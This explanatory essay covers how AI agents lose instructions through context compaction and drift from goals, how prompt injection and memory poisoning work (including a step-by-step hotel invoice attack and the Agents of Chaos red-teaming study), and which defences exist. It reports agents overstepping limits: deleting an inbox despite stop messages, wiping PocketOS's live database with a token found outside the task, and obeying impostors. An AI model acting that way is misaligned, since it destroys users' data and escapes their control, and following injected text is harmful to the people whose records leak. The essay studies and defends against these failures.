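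To try to measure the effect, Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8, while writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Among tasks of the same length, each extra feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But agents had improved just as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. This is METR's best reply to the criticism, though it can't show whether agents are improving as fast on work far messier than anything in the collection. The judgement tests of November 2026 are a first attempt to measure performance on such work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, called them a welcome change, according to Newsroom America.

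*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) criticizes METR's chart by comparing it with the companies' own records. It calculates that at 80 percent success, horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the frontier as of 1 September, the article gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out to about 12 minutes.

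Naam inferred the 26.7-hour estimate from a general index of AI ability. METR did not measure it, and it looks too high. If a model's 50 percent horizon is a working week and the ratio between its 50 and 80 percent horizons is similar to those of the three models above, its 80 percent horizon would be between 4 and 10 hours. That is 20 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the figure of 33 is plausible but 133 probably isn't.

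Two differences between the data sets could explain much of the remaining gap. First, some of the researchers' requests may be impossible, an objection Naam lists among the responses to the article. In METR's original collection, by contrast, people had solved every task at least once. Even a few impossible requests greatly shorten the horizon at high success rates. If 15 percent of requests are impossible and the rest follow Ord's formula, the 80 percent horizon shrinks from a third of the 50 percent horizon to about a ninth.

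The other is that METR times people who are new to the project. In a small test on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's "two to four hours" refers to researchers who know the project, a typical three-hour task might take a contractor between 15 and 54 hours. The agents' 46 percent success rate on such tasks would then be close to the rate expected from METR's working-week horizon.

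Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing much more slowly than METR's. OpenAI's success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent over seven months, but this isn't enough to test his claim, because the implied growth in the horizon depends on the curve assumed between success rate and task length. Under Ord's formula, the 50 percent horizon nearly doubled. With a slope as shallow as METR's for Opus 4.6, it grew about sixfold. A doubling every 3.6 months would have multiplied it by almost four.

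## How agents lose their instructions and goals

An agent can finish a long job and still break a rule its user set at the start. Suppose the hotel company's manager asks the agent to work through a backlog of guest complaints and adds, "Don't refund anyone until I've approved it." Three hours later, the agent refunds 40 guests without approval. The rule may be missing from the context because compaction replaced the manager's message with a summary that omitted the rule. It may still be in the context but have too little influence on what the model does next. Or the agent may now be pursuing a different goal, such as keeping guests happy above all else.

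If an agent issues refunds without asking for the approval a rule requires, an engineer can look for the cause by searching the context for the rule, then rerunning the last step with the rule repeated just before the decision. The forum post *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) proposes the second test. If the agent now asks for approval, it had only lost track of the rule. If it still issues the refunds, the problem may lie in its values.

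### An inbox cleanup

The best-known case of an agent losing an instruction happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make AI systems do what people intend. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she told it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". The instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she says the agent lost the instruction in the process.

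The agent began deleting emails. Yue's screenshots show commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. She sent three messages telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and shut it down. Fortune (2026) reports that she lost her entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails, which better fits commands that spared some emails.

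Yue's explanation is plausible but incomplete. She had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one, which could also have influenced the agent. Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored her messages to stop, because she sent them after it had happened. OpenClaw may have held the messages until the current commands finished, or the model may have received them and continued anyway.

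Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation in 100 sessions with gpt-oss-120b, an older OpenAI model that anyone can download. The agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, the user sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise anything, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8 percent), compared with 28 of the 75 where the rule was missing (37 percent).

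### Governance Decay

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested the same failure with more models and more kinds of rule. In each run, the agent received a rule, did some harmless work, and then got a request it couldn't fulfil without breaking the rule. For example, the rule forbade emailing anyone outside the company, and the user later asked the agent to send a contract to an external lawyer. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden action.

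Chen ran seven models on nine tasks under seven conditions, three times each, for 1,323 runs. The table shows how often each model took the forbidden action in two of those conditions. In a third condition, the rule stayed in the uncompacted context, and no model broke it.

| Model | No rule stated | Rule stated, then one compaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
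| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |
| All | 47% | 30% |

DeepSeek and Kimi did worse after compaction than when they were given no rule at all. Chen suggests that a summary can make the pending task look routine, but each figure comes from only 27 runs, so the difference could also be due to chance.

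The violations depended on whether the rule remained in the summary. Another language model judged whether it did for five of the seven models, including in runs with bulky or hostile material in the context. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where it remained and in 38 percent of the 315 runs where it didn't. The rate without the rule is well below 100 percent because models often decline such requests anyway.

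A further test with GLM-5.1 shows that the missing rule caused the violations. The model obeyed the rule throughout an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. Given a summary without the rule, the model broke the rule 60 percent of the time. When Chen added the rule back to that summary, the violation rate fell to zero.

### Which model writes the summary

One model can summarise while another acts, so Chen tested different combinations of models on the five company-specific tasks. Each figure below is the violation rate over 15 runs.

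| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main experiment because its own summaries keep the rule. When it was given a summary from DeepSeek, it broke the rule in about half its runs. A company that switches to a cheaper model for summaries could therefore make its agent less safe without changing the model that acts. Chen's conclusion that only the summariser matters is too strong, because with DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule 93 percent of the time and Claude 33 percent.

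The kind of rule mattered even more. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one company, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write only in English, but by 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database. Models learn general norms in training and tend to follow them without a reminder, but they can't know a company's spending limit unless it is in the context. A safety test that covers only general norms would miss most of the increase in violations.

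Where a rule is stored also affects how well the agent follows it after compaction. Harnesses usually keep the system message, the developer's standing text at the top of the context, out of compaction, and violations of rules stored there did not increase. When the same rules came from a user's message, violations rose by 50 points after compaction, compared with 45 when they came from the agent's memory and 33 when they came from a tool's output. After the deletions, Yue's agent saved a "hard rule" to its memory that it must get approval first. That rule protects her only if the harness reloads it after each compaction.

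### How common is this in real work?

Chen's 30 percent isn't an estimate for real deployments, because the tasks are short and artificial and Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short. In a separate test, the violation rate rose from 7 percent with 300-word summaries to 28 percent with 15-word ones. Real summaries are usually much longer, but a long job is also summarized more times. In Chen's test of repeated compaction, the violation rate reached 78 percent after four rounds.

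Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) provide more realistic evidence in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They had agents rebuild command-line programs from scratch, which takes hours, under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summarising prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two.

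Here too, models differed widely in how many of the three rules their summaries left out. The average over all summaries was 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that better models may reduce the problem, although these three are no longer the newest.

The loss is hard to notice, because an agent can do the job well without the rules. In the same study, how early the harness compacted made little difference to the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. An agent that forgets what it has built can look at its files, but a rule about how to work often exists only in the conversation. (The missing rules didn't start the cheating in these runs, since it began before the first compaction.)

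Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real programming sessions in which people had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries kept 81 percent of the instructions. The summaries lost 6 percent of the requirements for what to build, but 36 percent of the instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. For the hotel's manager, a summary is therefore more likely to keep "answer the complaints" than "don't refund anyone".

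### Putting the rules back

The obvious remedy is to keep rules out of the summary. In Chen's version, called constraint pinning, the harness stores each rule separately and inserts it word for word after every compaction. Violations fell to zero in all seven models, and each insertion added about 47 tokens. The agents didn't become overcautious either, completing 99 percent of permitted requests, compared with 90 percent when the rule was just part of the history.

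Wang and colleagues automated the task of identifying rules with a small language model that reads each user message and adds any rule to a register. In their tests, ordinary compaction kept 17 percent of the rules on average, while the register contained over 90 percent. A second model then chose between two responses, only one of which obeyed the rule. It chose correctly 93 to 96 percent of the time with the register and about 54 percent of the time without it, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

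Users can help a little by stating a rule forcefully. With one summariser, calling a rule important and saying that it applied to the whole session raised its survival rate from 9 to 24 percent, which is still too low for wording alone to replace a register.

A register can't store a rule that nobody has put into words, and one built only from user messages will leave out a policy the agent found in a company document. It also has to drop rules that the user withdraws, or the agent will keep asking for approval it no longer needs. Hostile text in the material an agent reads can make a summary more likely to omit a rule, and it can persuade the agent that a reinserted rule no longer applies.

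An agent may also disobey a rule it has just received. In their inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the "don't act" instruction after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. That is less than half the earlier rate, but far too high for such a damaging action. A harness can block deletions until the user approves them, whether or not the model remembers the rule.

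### Goal drift

The 13 sessions show that an agent can break a rule that is still in its context. Experiments on goal drift test this more directly by keeping the goal in the context for the whole run and checking whether the agent sticks to it.

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put an agent in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system message gives it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent receives emails and news articles that favour profit, such as a complaint from a pension trustee about poor returns. None of them contains an order to change its goal.

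To measure drift, Arike and colleagues compared the share of the budget that went into suitable stocks with the share in a run without pressure:

drift = share without pressure − share under pressure

If the agent invests 80 percent of its budget in low-emission stocks without pressure and 60 percent under pressure, its drift score is 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and negative values count as 0.

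When the system message only stated the goal, all four models drifted. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

A harder version told the agent to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks after the switch, even when it had pursued profit for 64 quarters and over 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Models failed to sell their old stocks more often than they bought new ones of the wrong kind. At the end of the runs that combined the switch with outside pressure, the researchers asked each model what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a goal that conflicted with its instructions, while GPT-4o mini did in most runs. Judging by its own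 description, GPT-4o mini's goal itself seems to have changed.

When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instruction wasn't the main cause. The drift returned when they filled the history with examples of the agent giving nonsensical replies. They suggest that a model tends to continue the pattern of its own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this weren't statistically significant.

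### Drift in newer models

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under pressure alone, these models barely drifted over 30 quarters. But when the models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini that doesn't reason before acting continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

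When models took over after a long temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully within ten quarters. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money to match it, but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. This looks more like poor follow-through than a change of goal. Unclear instructions may also have contributed, since GPT-5-mini did much better after a pressure-only takeover when the system message said explicitly that the budget included existing holdings.

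These results matter for any product that changes models partway through a job, because a strong model may inherit the habits of a weaker one along with its history. The results also depend on the setting, and in a simulated emergency room most models recovered well after taking over.

The emergency-room goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. An agent that "drifts" here may be acting on values from its training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports such a pattern in three models, which readily dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy but resisted pressure to compromise either. Violations also tended to increase as a run went on, so an agent that obeys a rule early in a run may break it later.

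### Wrong goals or a hot mess?

An agent that fails could be steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or it could be acting inconsistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which is more common by running the same task many times and dividing the error in two:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the error of the average result, and variance measures how much the results differ from run to run. Suppose the hotel's agent should set a 10 percent discount. If it sets 15 percent every time, the squared error is 25, all of it from bias, and the incoherence is 0. If it sets 5 percent in half the runs and 15 percent in the other half, the squared error is also 25, but the average is right, so all of the error comes from variance and the incoherence is 1.

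Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance, even among attempts at the same question. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. The researchers expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, except where training rewards the wrong thing.

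In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the paper's incoherence measure has little to do with danger. A model that almost never errs can have an incoherence near 1 if its few errors are random, and still be very good at pursuing a harmful goal. RobertM also reads most of the experiments as showing that larger models are equally or more consistent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) questions the finding about reasoning length. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, so the effect could come from the questions rather than the models.

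In replies in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, members of the paper's team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing term and that they had overstated some implications, and they revised the accompanying blog post. But they defended the link between incoherence and length as extremely robust. They also argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome.

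The link with length seems to describe these models accurately, whatever its cause. It is weak evidence about agents with wrong goals, because nearly all the tasks had a clear right answer and gave the models nothing to gain by pursuing another aim. The team also acknowledged that it hadn't studied whether errors are consistent within a single run.

Measuring incoherence across sessions leaves a serious gap in the study of lost instructions, because it doesn't show how consistently an agent acts within a session. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. If a session with deletions counts as 1 and one without as 0, the bias² is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21, so the incoherence, or variance's share of the total error, is 0.70. By this measure, the failure is mostly random. Yet Yue's agent acted consistently once it had started, and one of its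 commands included a comment about looping until everything old was gone.

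## Hostile content and corrupted memory

An outsider can also get an agent to break its owner's rules. Suppose the hotel's agent sorts incoming email, and a stranger sends a booking enquiry with a hidden request to forward recent guest records to an outside address. This attack is called a prompt injection, and it succeeds if the agent follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read.

### Why the agent can't separate information from instructions

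A conventional database can receive a command separately from its data, which prevents it from running a customer's name as a command. A language model has no such separation, because a manager's request, the developer's rules and a stranger's email all reach it as tokens in one context. Harnesses mark where each part came from, and developers train models to give a user's message more authority than a web page. But the marks are also tokens, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow them.

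Agents can't ignore every instruction in outside material. A coding agent has to follow the setup steps in a project's documentation, and an email assistant should act when a guest asks to change a date. The model therefore has to judge which requests its user would want it to carry out, but an attacker can make a harmful request look routine.

The possible damage depends on what else the agent can do. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison called the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". The hotel's email agent has all three, so a single email could be enough to steal guest records. Without access to those records, the agent would have little to leak, but it could still do harm if it can delete files or make payments.

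### One false entry, from email to invoice

Without long-term memory, an injection lasts only as long as the context that contains it. Memory poisoning plants false or hostile content in an agent's memory, where it can influence later sessions. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, give the example of an email that misrepresents a user's preference about where to send invoices. At the hotel, the attack might go like this:

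1. In March, an attacker who has broken into a laundry supplier's mailbox sends the hotel a price list. It includes a false statement that the hotel copies its invoices to an outside accountant.
2. The agent summarises the prices correctly. When the session ends, the harness has a model extract facts worth keeping, and the model stores the accountant's address as a hotel preference. The entry doesn't record that it came from a supplier.
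3. In May, the manager asks the agent to invoice a conference organiser. The harness searches the memory for entries about invoices and puts the false one into the context beside genuine preferences.
4. The agent sends the invoice to the organiser and a copy to the attacker. The manager's request was harmless, and the March email is no longer in the context.
5. The harness stores a record of the completed task, including the copy. If somebody later deletes the March entry, this record can still suggest that copying invoices is normal practice.

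In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) list four ways an attacker can get a malicious entry into an agent's memory: an explicit request to remember something, a standing policy of saving useful facts, compaction, and the conversion of a finished task into a reusable skill. A poisoned skill can be especially persistent, because an agent that refines its own skills may treat every error-free run as proof that the steps are right.

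### From AgentPoison to current models

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), an early demonstration of memory poisoning, planted a few records in an agent's memory or knowledge base and used a trigger to make the agent retrieve them. The attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on average, with less than 0.1 percent of the records poisoned. But the attacker needed direct access to the records, which few outsiders have.

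MINJA, an attack that Dong, Xu and colleagues presented in 2025, removed that requirement. The attacker was an ordinary user who only sent queries to the agent, and the agent wrote the harmful records into a memory shared with other users. Keeping a separate memory for each user would block this route, but not the one through the hotel's email.

Yang and colleagues measured that route in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They appended hostile text to one tool result in the first session, then let the agent carry on with ordinary work in banking, travel, office and chat tasks. The share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted is

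P(affected) = P(retrieved) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

The table gives results in percent for 93 task sequences, each within one area. For the last column, another model first tuned the attack to the memory system being tested.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on, if retrieved | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, tuned attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
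| A-MEM | 99 | 90 | 23 | 21 | 44 |
| Memora | 98 | 86 | 24 | 20 | 30 |
| Letta | 99 | 65 | 24 | 15 | 46 |
| Mem0 | 61 | 57 | 14 | 8 | 21 |
| Graphiti | 98 | 33 | 23 | 8 | 9 |

Four of the five systems almost always stored the hostile text in some form, so they differed mostly at retrieval. Graphiti stored the full text but usually returned only short facts about how things relate, which often left out the attack. Tuning mainly made the agent more likely to act on what it retrieved. With Letta, the rate at which it did so rose from 24 to 64 percent.

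A memory full of ordinary material offers some protection. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 harmless conversations and mixed tasks from all four areas, Letta's rate fell to zero and Memora's to 5 percent. But the agent with Memora still did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45 percent of the task sequences, which is enough for an attacker who wants a single bank transfer.

Dash and colleagues compared two complete agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the older gpt-oss-120b. To succeed, an attack had to get an entry into memory and then influence a later session. Multiplying the success rates of these two steps for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall rate of about 5 percent for OpenClaw and 43 percent for Hermes. Hermes saves information more readily and puts its memory into the context at the start of every session, which helps it remember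 but also makes it easier to poison. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model requests it.

### Attacks spread over many steps

An attacker can also split a harmful request into parts that each look reasonable. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 644 cases in 28 simulated settings. One model planned each attack, another adapted it to the agent's responses, and a third judged whether it had worked. The table shows success rates in percent for two of the five kinds of attack, with an ordinary one-step injection for comparison.

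| Model | One-step injection | Injection over up to five steps | Memory poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3 | 82 | 93 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 51 | 87 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 80 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41 | 43 | 67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 22 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 39 |

A single hostile message almost never worked against GPT-5.1, but the multi-step attack succeeded about one time in five. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra steps, because the multi-step attacks also adapted to the agent, while the one-step attack used a standard message. When Jiang and colleagues varied the number of steps and the amount of rewriting separately, adding steps raised the success rate more than adding rewriting did.

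Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every injection of both kinds, but poisoned memories worked against it in 39 percent of cases. The false entries made a harmful request look like something the user had approved long ago, so the model had no suspicious command to reject. A malicious user who split a forbidden job into harmless-looking tool calls succeeded 73 percent of the time, the highest rate of any attack on this model. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may resist better.

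### Agents of Chaos

These benchmarks specify who the agent works for. In real use, an agent may receive messages from its owner, the owner's colleagues, strangers and other agents on the same day. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with six OpenClaw agents, four running the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, persistent memory and access to the chat service Discord. It could run commands freely and edit its own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

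The agents did much of what strangers asked. One gave a list of 124 emails, and then the contents of nine, to a researcher who wasn't its owner. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number mentioned in an email, but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email.

Impersonation worked when the attacker moved to a new conversation. A researcher changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent checked the account's permanent ID in the original channel and refused to cooperate. When the researcher opened a new private channel, the agent had no record of that exchange and accepted the display name as proof of identity. It then deleted its memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access at the researcher's request.

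In the clearest case of corrupted memory, a researcher made a friendly proposal that they and the agent write a "constitution" for the Discord server together. The agent saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added a list of banned members and special days on which the agent was to behave in certain ways. The agent tried to persuade other agents to shut down, removed people from the server and shared the document with another agent without being asked. A check of the memory when the agent saved the link would have found nothing wrong, because the researcher added the harmful text afterwards.

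Other attacks failed. One agent decoded a disguised message, identified it as an attempt to steal data and refused to pass it on. Two agents rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. But they checked the claim by messaging the owner's Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the claim had been true.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or forcefully. An agent's files name its owner, but the model can't verify that a message comes from that person. Checking the owner's permanent Discord ID would help on Discord, but not with orders sent by email. The researchers wanted to find out whether such failures occur, so they didn't estimate how often. The agents also had far broader permissions than a cautious company would grant.

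### Training models to resist

Developers can train a model on examples of hostile content so that it learns to continue with the user's task. This requires no change to the harness, and it has helped. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

Attack success rates depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attacks failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in 86 percent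 of cases after ten attempts, so some targets must be much harder to attack than others.

A separate detector can screen incoming text before the agent reads it, but this requires extra processing and produces some false alarms. PromptArmor, the best of four detectors that Dash and colleagues tested, wrongly flagged only 1 percent of harmless material. It caught 84 percent of attacks that contained recognisable commands, but only 43 percent of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. Another detector, DataFilter, flagged more than half of the harmless material. Retraining two of the detectors on memory attacks raised their overall detection rates by less than ten percentage points.

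Protection against one attack may not carry over to another. In Jiang and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, a detector cut the success rate from 80 to 13 percent for multi-step injection, but only from 63 to 32 percent for memory poisoning. Attackers also adapt to defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks designed to defeat them, and the attacks succeeded over 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

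### Recording where memories came from

The hotel's false entry was dangerous partly because the memory no longer showed that a supplier had sent it. Dash and colleagues recommend recording each entry's source, or provenance, so that the harness can quarantine material from outsiders or give it less weight. The hotel could then accept a supplier's email as evidence of laundry prices, but not of where its own invoices should go.

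The source label has to stay with an entry through every later change. If the harness records the May invoice as the agent's own experience, the instruction copied from it will appear to come from a trusted source. Any entry that draws on untrusted material, including a summary or lesson, should therefore be labelled untrusted too. In a heavily used memory store, this could leave much of the memory labelled untrusted, and the harness would then have to ask a person more often or do without useful information. Dash and colleagues propose provenance tracking but don't test it, so its effect on attacks and on ordinary work is still unknown.

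*MemPoison* (2026) finds that defences that check an entry only when it enters the memory store become much less effective against anything subtler than a directly corrupted record. For example, two entries may be harmful only in combination, or an entry may matter only in a particular situation.

### Keeping the plan away from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack. It uses two models and a program that controls what they can do. Suppose the manager asks the hotel's agent to send the laundry's latest quote to the accountant:

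1. The first model receives the manager's request but not the email. It writes a short program: find the email, extract the quote, look up the accountant in the hotel's contacts, and send the quote there.
2. The second model reads the email and extracts the quote. It has no tools, so hostile text can't make it send anything.
3. The controlling software runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks whether a policy allows that value to go to that recipient.

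Under CaMeL, a hostile email can still supply a false price, but it can't add a recipient to the plan. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. It also used nearly three times as many tokens.

Someone has to write CaMeL's policies, and under a strict policy the system will often stop to ask the user. CaMeL also has trouble when the right plan depends on the untrusted text, as when the manager says, "Do whatever the guest asks in this email." Long-term memory can also undermine the separation. If the first model plans with the false invoice entry in its context, the attacker's text has reached the trusted side, so the separation works only if the harness also treats memories that came from outside sources as untrusted data.

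### Limiting combined powers

A simpler defence is to withhold one of the agent's dangerous capabilities. Under Meta's 2025 "Rule of Two", an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three capabilities in a session: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that summarises strangers' emails could have access to the guest records if it can't send messages or change anything.

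The rule works even against an injection nobody has seen before, but it rules out much of what people want from a personal agent. An assistant that reads incoming email, knows the user's affairs and replies on its own has all three properties. To comply, the user has to approve its replies or restrict whose emails it reads.

Memory can also connect sessions that each follow the rule. On Monday the hotel's agent might browse the web without access to guest records, and on Tuesday it might handle those records and send email without reading outside content. If both sessions use the same memory, a web page from Monday can influence an email on Tuesday. The rule should therefore apply to all sessions that share a memory as a group, or the harness should keep memory entries from the web out of Tuesday's context.

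Developers don't expect to eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved and compared it to scams against people. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning that month. Shapira and colleagues call prompt injection a structural feature of systems that receive instructions and data as the same kind of tokens. Better training makes attacks succeed less often, but an attacker can keep trying. Restrictions outside the model offer firmer protection, because an agent with no means of sending guest records can't leak them, even if a malicious email persuades it to try.

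## How agents have damaged real systems

Agents have also destroyed data when nobody was trying to mislead them. In the best-documented case, an agent doing a routine programming job left car rental companies without their bookings on a Saturday morning.

### PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation, payment and customer-record software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database. The agent was Cursor, another company's product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. (Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrongly describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic.)

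The founder of PocketOS, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this account:

1. The agent was working in staging, a separate version of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch between login credentials.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
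3. To do this it needed a token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It sent Railway a single deletion request, and Railway's software carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database. The whole thing took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and hadn't checked. It also quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requests them. Crane calls this a confession. (The rule was about git commands, so it didn't literally cover storage volumes, but its purpose was clear enough.)

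The agent's explanation is better evidence of what it failed to check than of why it acted. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, and in experiments Anthropic published in September, models' answers about their own conduct changed with the wording of the question.

Press reports differ on which credential the agent used, but Crane's and Railway's accounts are consistent. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. Abdelwahab, Railway's head of solutions, confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that it gave access to everything in the account. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about who was to blame for that broad access. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway's steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

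The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of the customers. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered all the data, two days after the deletion, according to Mallett. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

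PocketOS was also lucky. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume through the same kind of request. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions made through Railway's website. In another thread, *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, a user named shkumbin asked Railway to look for a deleted database as a one-time exception. Railway's support bot replied that the company reserved its recovery tools for catastrophic cases.

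Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions by programs. The delay protects customers whether the request comes from an agent, a faulty script or a tired employee.

### Files on personal computers

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and the agent deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) dates the deletion to 4 November 2026. The agent's explanation cited carelessness, which doesn't identify what it had misjudged. Baude recovered the files from Dropbox, which keeps old versions where the agent couldn't reach them.

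Willison (2025) records an accident from December 2025 with a clearer cause. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran a command to delete three project folders, but the command also listed "~/", the shorthand for the user's home directory. It deleted most of what was on the user's Mac. A simple program could have caught this mistake, since a coding agent almost never has a good reason to delete a home directory.

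The podcast About Claude AI describes another case in *Fifteen Years in a Single Command*. Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an agent for non-programmers, to tidy his wife's desktop. The agent deleted about 15,000 family photos with one command. A little-known iCloud feature still had copies, which would have expired within days.

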